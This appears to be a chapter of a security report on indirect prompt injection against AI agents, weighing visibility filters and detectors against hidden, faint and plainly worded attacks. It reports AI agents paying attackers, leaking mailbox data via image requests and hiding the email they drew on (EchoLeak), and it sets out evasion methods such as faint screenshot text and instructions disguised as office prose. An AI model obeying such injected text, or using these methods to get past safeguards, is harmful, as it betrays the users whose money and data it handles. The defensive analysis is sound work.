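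Zscaler did not run the agent on a version of the page without the hidden text, so its test can't show how many of the four models would have paid anyway. Some may have paid only because of the hidden steps, since the visible page just offers a key for sale, and an agent asked to solve a coding problem might look for another library. But an agent that had settled on this library and could pay without asking would have the same reason to buy the key as a human developer. A detector would have no basis for classifying the visible offer as an injection, because it isn't addressed to a machine and doesn't override any instructions.

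The payments to the Ethereum address were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks the operators may have used the address in earlier attacks. So there is no sign that an agent outside the laboratory ever paid. Zscaler also found ten GitHub repositories that link to similar sites, with pretexts such as copyright disputes and market analyses.

### A copy of a cryptocurrency site

The second site in the report posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at an address ending in .auction. Hidden text near the bottom of the page instructed language models to ignore earlier instructions, treat the site as DeBank's authoritative address, rank it first for searches such as whether DeBank is safe, and avoid the word "auction". The text also included made-up evidence that the site was trustworthy, such as a user score of 9.9 out of 10. Mascellino reported both campaigns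 in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 6 July 2026).

Zscaler asked the same 26 models which addresses were trustworthy for DeBank. None accepted the copy when the genuine DeBank site was among the pages. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the pages included other web sources but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the copy was the only page.

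A filter would have removed the hidden block, which contained the only instructions to a model. It would have left the visible imitation and the page title, which used DeBank's name to attract searches. Zscaler did not test the site without its hidden text, so either the instructions or the imitation may have caused the two mistakes. The genuine site was enough to prevent both, even with the hidden text in place. Looking up the official address also protects an agent against copies that contain no hidden text, which a filter can't do.

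### Hidden text that people put there for good reasons

Much hidden text is useful. Shops and help pages often fold long answers into sections that the browser does not display until the user clicks to open them. An agent that receives only the text visible when the page loads would miss a delivery charge or return policy in these sections. It could open every section first, but that takes time, and the filter would then also pass any injection in them.

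Text for screen readers is harder to replace. A chart's figures may be available as text only in the image's alternative text, and an icon button's purpose only in an ARIA attribute. If a filter deletes these, an agent working from text loses information that a sighted person would get from the picture, but if the filter keeps them, attackers can use them too. Guo and Wei's sanitizer deleted enough alternative text to prevent 60% of the attacks placed there, but barely affected attacks through ARIA attributes.

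Li counted hidden text in 2,229 ordinary Office files from public collections. Of the presentations, 71% had speaker notes, which do not appear during a slide show, and 5% had text outside the edge of a slide. Hidden text appeared in 7% of Word documents and hidden sheets in 6% of spreadsheets. A filter that removed speaker notes would often discard the explanation of the slides, and a detector that treated notes as suspicious would flag most presentations.

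Filtering can also wrongly remove text that people see. Li found 12 places where extractors drop visible content, including Word headers, footers and footnotes. One of his test files is a manual whose footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi, and an assistant that receives only the main text would leave that limit out of its summary. Li's defense, Prism, reads the file's visibility rules without drawing the page and passes on only what Office would display. It takes about half a millisecond per document, and uses a slower method that draws the page when the rules don't settle what is visible.

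Hidden text has its most specialized uses on GitHub. Even after Nakibly and Babo removed the routine markers left by automated tools, about 4.9 million items in their collection contained hidden text, with one confirmed attack for every 114,000 such items. Many projects put guidance for contributors in comments inside their bug report forms. Others use comments to coordinate their own agents. An agent posts a hidden note that it has taken on a task, and the others leave the task alone. Nakibly and Babo confirmed 1,519 of these coordinating texts, and their number grew fivefold in four months. Stripping all comments would stop these agents from working together. It would also close a security hole, since anyone who can comment on a project can write a similar note, and 47 of the coordinating texts record an approval or a skipped check.

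### How much a filter cuts successful attacks

The following calculation combines these results with the web counts. Let h be the share of injections that are hidden, f the share of hidden injections that the filter catches, and r the share of blocked attackers who respond by making their text visible. Assume for now that hidden and visible injections succeed equally often.

Out of 100 injections, the filter blocks 100 × h × f, and a share r of these return as visible text. The number of successful attacks therefore falls by

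h × f × (1 − r).

If 62% of injections are hidden (h = 0.62) and the filter catches 90% of those (f = 0.9), it blocks about 56 of every 100 injections. If half of the blocked attackers switch to visible text, it blocks only 28. The table shows this case and others, all with f at 0.9. The lower value of h comes from Unit 42's finding that 37.8% of injections were visible, and the higher one from the 8.0% that were visible among those Khodayari and colleagues could still judge.

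| Hidden share (h) | No attacker switches (r = 0) | Half switch (r = 0.5) | All switch (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 56% | 28% | 0% |
| 0.92 | 83% | 41% | 0% |

The value of r matters more than the difference between the two counts. Even with the higher hidden share, the filter prevents fewer than half of the successes if half of the blocked attackers adapt. None of these studies measured r, and it probably differs between groups. A site owner who put a joke for scrapers in a comment has little reason to rewrite it, but a thief who loses income has a strong reason to adapt. The operators of the fake library already had a visible request on the page.

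A value of 0.9 for f is also optimistic. In Guo and Wei's benchmark, sanitizing prevented about 65% of successful attacks through the carriers it handled best. If f is 0.65 and no attackers switch, the cut is 40% for the lower hidden share and 60% for the higher.

Hidden and visible injections may also succeed at different rates. Let k be the success rate of visible injections divided by that of hidden ones. The cut then becomes

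h × f × (1 − r × k) ÷ (h + (1 − h) × k).

The term in brackets on the right is the number of successes before filtering, and the rest is the number the filter prevents, minus those that return as visible text. Both are in units of the hidden success rate. The next table keeps f at 0.9. A negative figure means the filter increases the number of successful attacks.

| Success of visible text relative to hidden (k) | Hidden share (h) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
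|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as often (0.5) | 0.62 | 69% | 52% | 34% |
| Half as often (0.5) | 0.92 | 86% | 65% | 43% |
| Twice as often (2) | 0.62 | 40% | 0% | −40% |
| Twice as often (2) | 0.92 | 77% | 0% | −77% |

If visible text works less well than hidden text, the filter helps even when every blocked attacker switches, since they all move to a weaker method. If visible text works better, the filter does harm once r exceeds 1/k, because it pushes attackers toward the more effective method. When k is 2, the filter does harm if more than half of them switch.

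There is little evidence on k. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent built on a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with 30 trials for each setup. The agent leaked data every time when the instructions were in a page's body, its title or the text of a link, and in 96.7% of trials when they were in metadata, which browsers do not display. This supports equal success rates for hidden and visible instructions against a model that obeys nearly everything. But with every rate close to 100%, the test can't show a difference that might appear in a more resistant model.

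For an agent that reads HTML, k may well be above 1, because the surrounding code can reveal a hidden injection but not a visible one. For an agent that reads extracted text, hidden and visible words look the same, so k should be close to 1 when considering only the model.

People can lower k, because a user or site owner may notice a visible injection and stop the agent or delete the text. They will rarely notice a hidden one. An attacker who expects this has a reason to hide the text even if the model would follow a visible instruction just as readily. How far k falls depends on how often somebody notices the text before the agent acts on it.

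## Faint and small text in screenshots

An attacker can keep people from reading text without hiding it completely. Very pale letters are easy to miss, but the browser still draws them, so they appear in screenshots, where an agent can read them.

### Brave's attacks on Comet and Fellou

On October 21, 2025, the browser company Brave published two attacks on rival AI browsers. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes the first, an attack on Comet, the Perplexity browser that Brave had already attacked with invisible text. Comet lets a user take a screenshot of a page and ask a question about it. The researchers wrote instructions in an image in faint light blue letters on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot of the page, Comet's assistant treated the instructions as commands to use its browser tools.

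Chaikin and Sahib suspect that text recognition software extracted the words before the model received them, but they could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public. In either case, nothing separated the words in the image from the user's question. A screenshot also arrives with the user's request, so the model may treat its contents as more trustworthy than text on a page the agent fetched by itself.

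The second attack, on another AI browser called Fellou, used text in plain view. The user only had to ask Fellou to go to the attacker's page. Fellou then sent the page's visible text to its model along with the request, and the model followed the instructions on the page. Fellou had shown some resistance to hidden instructions, so visible ones may have worked better.

Brave reported the flaw in Fellou to its developer on August 20, 2025 and the flaw in Comet to Perplexity on October 1. Its disclosure timeline lists no reply or fix from either company. Opera, which makes the AI browser Neon, had asked Brave to hold back details of a third flaw, and Brave published them later. Brave competes with all three companies and gives no success rates, so its post shows that the attacks are possible but not how often they work.

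A visibility filter would not have helped Fellou's users, because the injected text was ordinary page text. It probably would not have helped Comet's users either, even though the injected text in that case was almost invisible.

### How a model reads letters that people overlook

In the Comet attack, the letters were part of an image. The code of such a page names an image file but contains no text element or text color for a filter to check.

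The filter would fail even if the attacker had written the faint letters as normal page text. It would delete them from the text it passes to the model, but they would still appear in the screenshot. To protect an agent that reads screenshots, a filter has to remove the text before the browser draws the page, or examine the screenshot itself.

A model can read such letters because it receives the picture as numbers. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. People make out fine detail mainly from differences in brightness, and light blue and yellow are both bright. The standard web colors with those names have a contrast ratio of only 1.4, but their blue values are 230 and 0, so the letters can stand out clearly to software that uses all three values. Brave does not give the exact colors it used, so the values in its screenshots may differ.

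Pixels also limit what an attacker can do. White letters on a white background have the same pixel values as the background, so they leave no trace in a screenshot. Very small type becomes illegible. In a screenshot at 96 pixels per inch, three-point type is about four pixels high and its lowercase letters are about two, too few to tell most of them apart. In a document scanned at 300 pixels per inch, the same type is about 12 pixels high, which may be enough. Many systems also shrink large images before the model processes them, which blurs small type further.

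### Where to set the cut-off

A filter that checks contrast needs a cut-off, but legitimate pages also contain a lot of pale text. The table applies three cut-offs to pairs of standard web colors. The first, 4.5, is the accessibility minimum that Khodayari and colleagues used to class text as hidden. The second, 3, is the ratio the accessibility guidelines accept for large type. The third, 1.6, is a looser value chosen to catch the colors in Brave's attack.

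| Text and background | Contrast ratio | Cut-off of 4.5 | Cut-off of 3 | Cut-off of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray on white | 3.95 | removes | keeps | keeps |
| Dark gray on white | 2.35 | removes | removes | keeps |
| White on orange | 1.97 | removes | removes | keeps |
| Light gray on white | 1.50 | removes | removes | removes |
| Light blue on yellow | 1.42 | removes | removes | removes |

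(The web color called "dark gray" is lighter than the one called "gray".)

A cut-off of 4.5 would delete gray captions and the white label on an orange button, so an agent that was buying something could miss the word "Buy". A cut-off of 1.6 removes text in the colors used in Brave's attack and does less damage, though it would still delete the light gray labels that many sites use for inactive buttons. But the attacker can then switch to small, dark gray type at the end of a page, which people could read but few would.

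So a loose cut-off pushes attackers toward more legible text without stopping them. This still helps, since more people might notice the attack. Combining contrast with size would be more precise than using either one, because pale text is easy to read in a headline but not in a footnote. A minimum size on its own probably does less damage to legitimate pages, which seldom use type below about six points.

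Contrast is also harder to measure in a screenshot than in page code. The code specifies the color of the text, but a program that has only the picture must estimate it. Browsers blend the edges of letters into the background to smooth them, so the thin strokes of small type never reach the color the designer chose. Ordinary small print can therefore measure as fainter than it is. If the background is a photograph, the contrast changes from one letter to the next.

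### Instructions in full view on the screen

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents obey instructions that a person could easily see on the screen. They built copies of five services and planted an instruction in each of 306 test cases. The instruction was in a pop-up on the copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in a message or an email on the copies of Messenger and an email service.

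The user always asked for something harmless, such as buying the cheapest glasses, booking a hotel in New York, summarizing the news or replying to messages. The injected texts were instructions for the agent to upload or delete the user's files, fill in a form with private information from a file, or run commands.

The researchers tested two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents control a whole machine, including its files and command line, and the ones tested work from screenshots. Browser-use agents work only inside a browser and can also read the page's code. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an agent completed the injected task, averaged over three runs.

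| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser use | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser use | 96.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 46.7 |

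Claude Sonnet 3.7 appears twice because the researchers ran it in both kinds of agent. They attribute its lower rates in the computer-use agent to Anthropic's training and extra defenses. That may explain the pop-up results, but the two kinds of agent also had different test cases. On Messenger, the computer-use agent did worse.

Injected tasks succeeded more often when they resembled the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.7% of the injected tasks when the user asked for replies to emails and 16.7% when the user asked for a summary. Replying to emails already involves sending messages. A warning in the agent's standing instructions made no consistent difference.

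A visibility filter would keep all of these texts, and it might make the pop-up attacks worse. One of the usual checks drops text that another element covers, so the filter would delete the genuine text under a pop-up and keep the attacker's.

Cao and colleagues assume that the user is not watching, but acknowledge that a user might see the message or pop-up and step in. They suggest that later research look for ways to hide the text from users while keeping it readable to agents in a screenshot. Brave's faint letters are an example, but no one in either project measured how much an agent's success rate drops as the text gets fainter.

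### Pop-ups that agents click

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) tested a simpler attack in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*. They added pop-ups to the screenshots given to agents built on five models from 2024 during desktop and web tasks. Each pop-up had a short phrase to attract the agent's attention, an instruction to click and, usually, an "OK" label. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared.

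This figure counts steps, not tasks. The researchers added a pop-up at every step where the screen had room for one, and a click led nowhere, so an agent could click the same kind of pop-up repeatedly within one task. The figure also comes from a test in which the attacker knew what the user had asked for and repeated it in the pop-up. When the researchers instead had a model guess the request from the screen, as a real advertiser would have to, the click rate fell to about a third. Click rates for fake virus warnings, which need no knowledge of the user, ranged from 90% of steps for one desktop agent to about 1% for an agent on web tasks.

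The words were what drew the clicks. Agents clicked blank pop-ups in less than 4% of steps.

Some of the agents received the accessibility tree as well as a screenshot, and for them the pop-up came with alternative text that repeated its message. When the researchers left the alternative text empty, the click rate fell from 91.8% to 68.1% on desktop tasks and from 62.1% to 42.9% on web tasks. A filter that drops alternative text would therefore have prevented between a quarter and a third of the clicks, since most of the attack's effect came from the words on the screen.

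Telling the agent once, in its standing instructions, to ignore pop-ups left the click rate almost unchanged. A more specific warning, which also told it to ignore instructions to click, cut the rate by about 25%. Adding the warning to the instructions at every step worked much better, and one screenshot agent based on GPT-4 Turbo then clicked in only 5.9% of steps. For an attack that needs only one click, the share of tasks is a more useful measure, and the agent still clicked at least once in 32% of tasks. A small change to the pop-up's wording raised that to 44%.

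The newest model tested in either study is GPT-5, so neither gives a success rate for models released in 2026. Current models may resist these attacks better, and attackers may have improved their wording.

### A detector that reads screenshots

If a filter on page code can't protect an agent that reads pixels, a developer can check the screenshot instead. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a detector that does this before the agent acts, using only the screenshot.

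The first of SnapGuard's two checks measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across an image. Normal pages vary a lot because they mix photographs, text and empty space. The researchers found that many injected images are unusually uniform, and they set the cut-off so that about 5% of harmless images would fall below it. A plain but genuine page, such as a login form, could also score low.

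SnapGuard's second check looks for faint text. It inverts every pixel with a brightness above 240, so a white background turns black while slightly darker letters stay as they were. For gray letters with a value of 230 on white, this raises the contrast ratio from 1.25 to nearly 17. SnapGuard then runs text recognition on both versions of the picture and searches the combined words for requests to click, give a password, follow a link or override instructions. Murray's approach is nearly the opposite, since it blurs low-contrast regions so that the software can't read more than a person could.

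The inversion also has a fixed cut-off and doesn't help with every color. It inverts letters with a value of 245 along with their white background, so they remain almost invisible. Standard yellow has a brightness of about 226 in the usual conversion to gray, so the inversion would leave a light blue message on plain yellow unchanged. SnapGuard would then depend on the recognition software reading the original picture.

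Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on eight published sets of attacks and compared it with a prompt that asked GPT-4o to judge each picture. The table gives the percentage of attacks each one caught and the percentage of harmless pictures it wrongly flagged.

| Test set | SnapGuard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench, browser use | 82 | 89 |
| VPI-Bench, computer use | 81 | 93 |
| Pop-ups | 70 | 84 |
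| Posts by ordinary users of a site | 71 | 92 |
| Elements added to a page to collect private data | 80 | 80 |
| Altered product images | 75 | 4 |
| Altered product images within screenshots | 13 | 0 |
| Pixel changes too small for people to see | 53 | 0 |
| Average of the eight | 66 | 55 |
| Harmless pictures wrongly flagged | 9 | 0 |

SnapGuard has a better average than GPT-4o and a better F1 score (0.75 against 0.71), which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number from 0 to 1. Its lead comes from attacks that alter images instead of writing out an instruction. GPT-4o caught more attacks on VPI-Bench, the pop-ups and the user posts, which contain readable instructions, and flagged no harmless pictures there. SnapGuard's advantage for such text is speed, at 1.8 seconds per picture against 14.5.

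The false alarms are a serious problem for an agent that takes many screenshots. The average false alarm rate of 9% combines 4% on images with text in them and 14% on screenshots. If each screenshot had an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, an agent that took ten per task would face at least one in 78% of tasks. The real figure is probably lower, because an agent often takes several pictures of the same page, but a developer could not let every alarm stop the agent.

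Without the inversion step, the detection rate fell from 66% to 57%. None of the eight sets consists specifically of faint text, so the tests don't show how often SnapGuard would catch attacks like Brave's.

### White type in a court filing

White text on a white page is invisible to an agent that reads screenshots but not to one that reads extracted text. In July 2026 the plaintiff in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, representing himself in a Connecticut court, put such text in a motion. It told any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it and to help reverse an earlier ruling by the court's chief clerk. Koebler's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026) gives the type size as three points, while Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* gives four. The passage of the decision quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections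 In Court Filings* (2026) mentions only "tiny-point type".

The judge, Walter Spader Jr., found the text because he was working on paper and noticed odd stretches of blank space, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). On July 31 he ordered the plaintiff to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. The plaintiff hid more messages in later filings, including a joke and a link to a cartoon. At the hearing on August 4, he said he had been auditing whether the court's AI read his documents.

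On August 6 Spader withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically. The case continues, but the plaintiff must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper.

Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings and that the judge had denied the motion after reading a printed copy. Spader still held that the attempt was wrong in itself, partly because the other side's lawyers might have used AI tools on the same document. He compared it to a private communication with a decision-maker that the opposing party can't see or answer.

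Hiding the request counted against the plaintiff. If he had written it in normal type, the judge and the other side could have read and answered it, and it might have passed as an eccentric argument. In white type, it could only reach software. The later hidden messages made the audit explanation even harder to accept, as National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It* points out. Pale gray type in a footer would be more ambiguous, because its author could call it a design choice.

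A Brazilian labor court had fined two lawyers for a similar trick in May 2026. The fine was a tenth of the disputed sum, about $16,000, according to Mondaq. That court did use AI, and its screening caught the passage before it reached the model.

If a lawyer's filter keeps a record of the text it deletes, that record is also evidence of an attempted injection. The news site 404 Media uploaded the Connecticut motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*. ChatGPT ruled against the motion. When asked about the hidden instructions, it said it had ignored them but took them as a reason to doubt the plaintiff's good faith. This was a single test, and a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of what influenced it.

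The sanction also filters out invisible text. A printer puts no ink on the page for white letters, so a scan of the printed motion would not contain them. But the plaintiff himself noted that he could still print light gray text, which the court would scan along with the rest of the page.

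## Instructions written as ordinary prose: the EchoLeak email

A request addressed to an AI, like the one in the Connecticut motion, looks strange to anyone who reads it, so its author has a reason to hide it. An attacker can instead word the request as routine office business for a human reader and leave it in normal black type. The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that one email could make Copilot send confidential data to an outsider.

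### From an email to a leak without a click

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, searching the user's mailbox, files and chat history. Anyone can email an employee, so anyone can put text where this search will find it. The researchers wrote a long email covering many office topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve part of it. The employee only had to ask Copilot about something the email covered and didn't need to open it.

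The model then had the email and the company's internal documents in the same input, and it followed the instructions in the email. They told the reader to add the most sensitive information available to a web address that the attacker controlled. Copilot's answer contained an image at that address. Browsers fetch images automatically, so the request for the image carried the data to the attacker's server. The email also told the reader never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not list it as a source.

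Microsoft's prompt injection classifier let the email through because the text read as a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but the researchers found ways around both safeguards.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that also began with an email but worked only if the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extension of leaks already seen in a dozen products. In his view, the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, text from attackers and a way to send data out.

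Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Aim Security published its findings on June 11. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no known exploitation and no action for customers to take.

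Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips certain links and images from outside messages and offers ways to restrict Copilot's use of outside email. Both changes work regardless of how an email is worded.

### Why there is nothing to remove

An ideal visibility filter would have passed the whole email, because the attack used no white type, tiny letters or text outside the visible area. Reddy and Gujral do mention "hidden instructions", but they explain that the attacker disguised them as normal business content. Murray's tool probably wouldn't even have checked whether the text was visible, since it does so only for passages worded like instructions to a language model.

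ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in the same year, also began with an email and ended by sending data from the user's inbox in a web request, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. But its instructions were invisible to a person reading the email, so a good hidden-text filter would have deleted them.

Searching for stock phrases doesn't help with EchoLeak either. The web counts came from searches for commands to ignore earlier instructions. A simple detector might also look for words such as "assistant" or "AI", but the EchoLeak email didn't mention an AI. A wider search for any request to collect, check or forward information would flag a large share of ordinary office email.

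Ravia suggests judging a message by the information it is meant to obtain rather than by its wording. The EchoLeak email came from outside the company but directed its reader to internal information. He calls this a scope violation and considers it the clearest warning sign in the attack. A detector could look for scope violations, but it might also flag an honest supplier who asks for an order number, since that is internal information too. Ravia describes detection of such emails as "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)", and his company sells this kind of protection.

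### BrowseSafe: detection by wording and position

Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic examples for training detectors. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 14,719 web pages meant to help fill that gap for browser agents. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, released the collection.

The researchers took text from real websites, anonymized it and wrapped it in HTML of eight styles. They also added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as comments and hidden form fields, to pages with and without injections. Without these distractors, a detector could score well just by treating every comment as suspicious. Average accuracy was 90.2% on pages with no distractors and 81.2% on pages with three.

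The researchers tested more than 20 models as detectors and scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages passed. Random guessing would score 50%. The table shows how the average score across models depended on wording.

| Wording | Description | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Direct commands and familiar trigger phrases | 84.9% |
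| Indirect | Professional language that presents the request as standard procedure | 77.1% |
| Stealth | No trigger words, with the request passed off as ordinary content | 74.6% |

The EchoLeak email is closest to the indirect style. The scores for the explicit, indirect and stealth styles understate how much detection differs in practice. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless pages would catch about 75% of attacks at the explicit score, 59% at the indirect score and 54% at the stealth score. Of the eleven types of attack, detectors did worst on those written in languages other than English, at 76.0%.

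Zhang and colleagues then compared injections in hidden parts of the page, including comments, data attributes and hidden form fields, with injections in visible paragraphs, lists, footers, table cells and block quotes. Detectors found the hidden injections more easily, and those in footers and table cells were the hardest to find.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of visibility, however, because the researchers also wrote the hidden and visible instructions differently. They inserted ready-made text into the hidden places, but for the visible ones they had a language model read the page and rewrite a passage so that the instruction fit the page's subject and style. A hidden comment written with the same care might be nearly as hard to detect.

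The combination is still realistic, since an attacker who hides text has little need to make it blend in. As a result, a visibility filter removes the injections that detectors already find most easily and leaves the well-written visible ones that detectors find hardest to catch.

### WAInjectBench: detection without explicit instructions

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, found a much larger effect of wording. They collected 991 injected texts from published attacks on web agents, along with 2,707 harmless ones. Two people marked whether each injected text contained an explicit instruction.

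The best single text detector was PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction. Liu and colleagues also counted the pieces flagged by at least one of five text detectors.

| Injected text | Pieces | Caught by PromptArmor | Caught by any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text from VPI-Bench | 114 | 96% | 98% |
| Page elements that collect personal data, with instructions | 62 | 92% | 100% |
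| Forum comments and issue reports | 84 | 61% | 61% |
| Emails and messages from VPI-Bench | 31 | 55% | 71% |
| Image captions with instructions | 94 | 40% | 40% |
| Pop-ups with instructions among other text | 216 | 1% | 1% |
| Image captions without instructions | 204 | 0% | 8% |
| Page elements that collect personal data, without instructions | 186 | 0% | 0% |

The rows without instructions are an extreme case, because their text may be only a misleading caption or a form field label. The EchoLeak email did contain instructions, so the row for emails and messages is a better comparison, though 31 pieces are too few for a precise rate.

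The pop-ups contained instructions too, but the surrounding text obscured them. When GPT-4o judged screenshots of the same attack, it caught 75%. An image detector can notice a pop-up because it changes how the page looks, but an email that looks like every other email has no such visual cue.

One of the detectors tests a text by its effect on a model. It asks the model to repeat a secret key and ignore whatever follows, then adds the text. If the model doesn't return the key, it has presumably followed the text instead. This method caught none of the 991 pieces. It seems particularly unsuited to prose like EchoLeak's, since instructions written for an employee give a model little reason to stop repeating a key.

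Liu and colleagues also reworded one attack without changing its aim or how visible the text was. They rewrote the forum comments and issue reports by hand to remove the explicit instructions, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. Their main results give 61% for the original texts, so the starting point is uncertain, but detection fell by at least two-fifths on either figure.

### A sixth problem on a five-problem quiz

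Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, did roughly the reverse. He planted several differently worded requests in one file and hid them all in the same way. He prepared two PDF versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version also contained text that software could extract but a reader could not see.

Some of this text was plainly written for an AI, with instructions to identify its provider and version, produce a cryptographic signature and include a phrase from *The Shining*. The rest was an ordinary sixth problem, a quadratic equation in the style of the other five.

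Howard gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, in fresh sessions, and asked for a complete answer sheet. Both solved the visible problems correctly. With the second version, neither carried out the requests addressed to an AI, and Codex wrote that it treated such notes as content, not instructions. But both also solved the sixth problem, though they mentioned that it was missing from the visible quiz. Claude explained that it had included the problem for completeness.

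All the added text was equally hidden, so hiding can't explain why the assistants treated parts of it differently. The sixth problem looked like part of the user's work, and the user had asked for a complete answer sheet, so answering it was a reasonable mistake. The problem was also harmless, while a request for a signature might have made the assistants suspicious however Howard had phrased it. Each assistant was run only once on each version, so the test shows that this can happen but not how often.

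A filter that checks all text for visibility would have removed the sixth problem. Murray's tool might have kept it, because an algebra exercise doesn't read like an instruction to a language model. If Howard had printed the problem in a footer, no visibility filter would have removed it, and an assistant would have had even less reason to leave it out.

Like some models in the summarizing test by Khodayari and colleagues, the two assistants noticed something odd about a text and acted on it anyway. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 15 models in *BrowseSafe++*, a larger successor to BrowseSafe. They asked each model whether a page contained an injection, and separately gave it an ordinary task on the same page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had flagged that injection when asked. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed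 the injection on 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%. A separate detector that blocks the page is therefore safer than relying on the agent's own ability to recognize an attack.

### Detecting an injection as detecting a lie

OpenAI doubts that separate detectors can solve the problem either. In its March 2026 post on designing agents, it discusses AI firewalling, a commonly recommended approach in which a program between the agent and the outside world sorts incoming text into injections and harmless content. OpenAI argues that these systems usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

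Its main example is an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email poses as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and lists plausible office tasks. It then claims that the recipient's assistant has permission to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In OpenAI's tests, the user asked for detailed research on that day's emails about a new employee process, and the attack worked half the time. Unlike the EchoLeak email, this one mentions an assistant, but so do many genuine emails in companies that use one.

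Whether the email is an attack depends on facts outside it, such as whether the meeting took place and whether the address belongs to the company. A colleague in human resources could honestly send nearly the same words. A detector given only the text must give both emails the same label. If 1% of emails with a certain wording are attacks, the detector must either miss all the attacks or block the 99% that are honest.

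A detector can do better if it also checks the sender's address, looks for the meeting in a calendar or compares the web address with a list of approved ones. OpenAI's argument therefore applies most strongly to detectors that judge wording alone. OpenAI proposes limiting the harm a deceived agent can do, as companies limit the refunds a customer service worker can give.

The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams and social engineering misleading, and the two do differ in at least one way. A scam usually works because a person believes something false. The EchoLeak email did not have to convince Copilot that the attacker was its employer, because the model could not reliably separate the email's instructions from the user's. A human assistant who found such an email in a manager's inbox might believe it and still not send company secrets to an outside address. The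 comparison explains why injections are hard to detect better than it explains why models follow them.

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder reports that the company was still optimistic that finding attacks and responding quickly could reduce the risk considerably. OpenAI also says that most attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

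### What an imperfect detector is worth

A detector can be useful even if it misses some injections, because attackers have to spend time finding wording that gets past it. The most recent figures come from BrowseSafe++, for which Chen and colleagues used 32,187 real injections from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, along with 6,488 from the older collection. They rewrote each page to protect privacy and made a copy without the injection, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognizing a topic or a layout.

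The table gives results for pages in HTML. The share of attacks caught is calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm rates.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model trained on the collection | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1% |

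BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented processor, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. At that price, a developer can check everything an agent reads. Its advantage shrinks on pages converted to Markdown, where it wrongly flags 7% of harmless pages.

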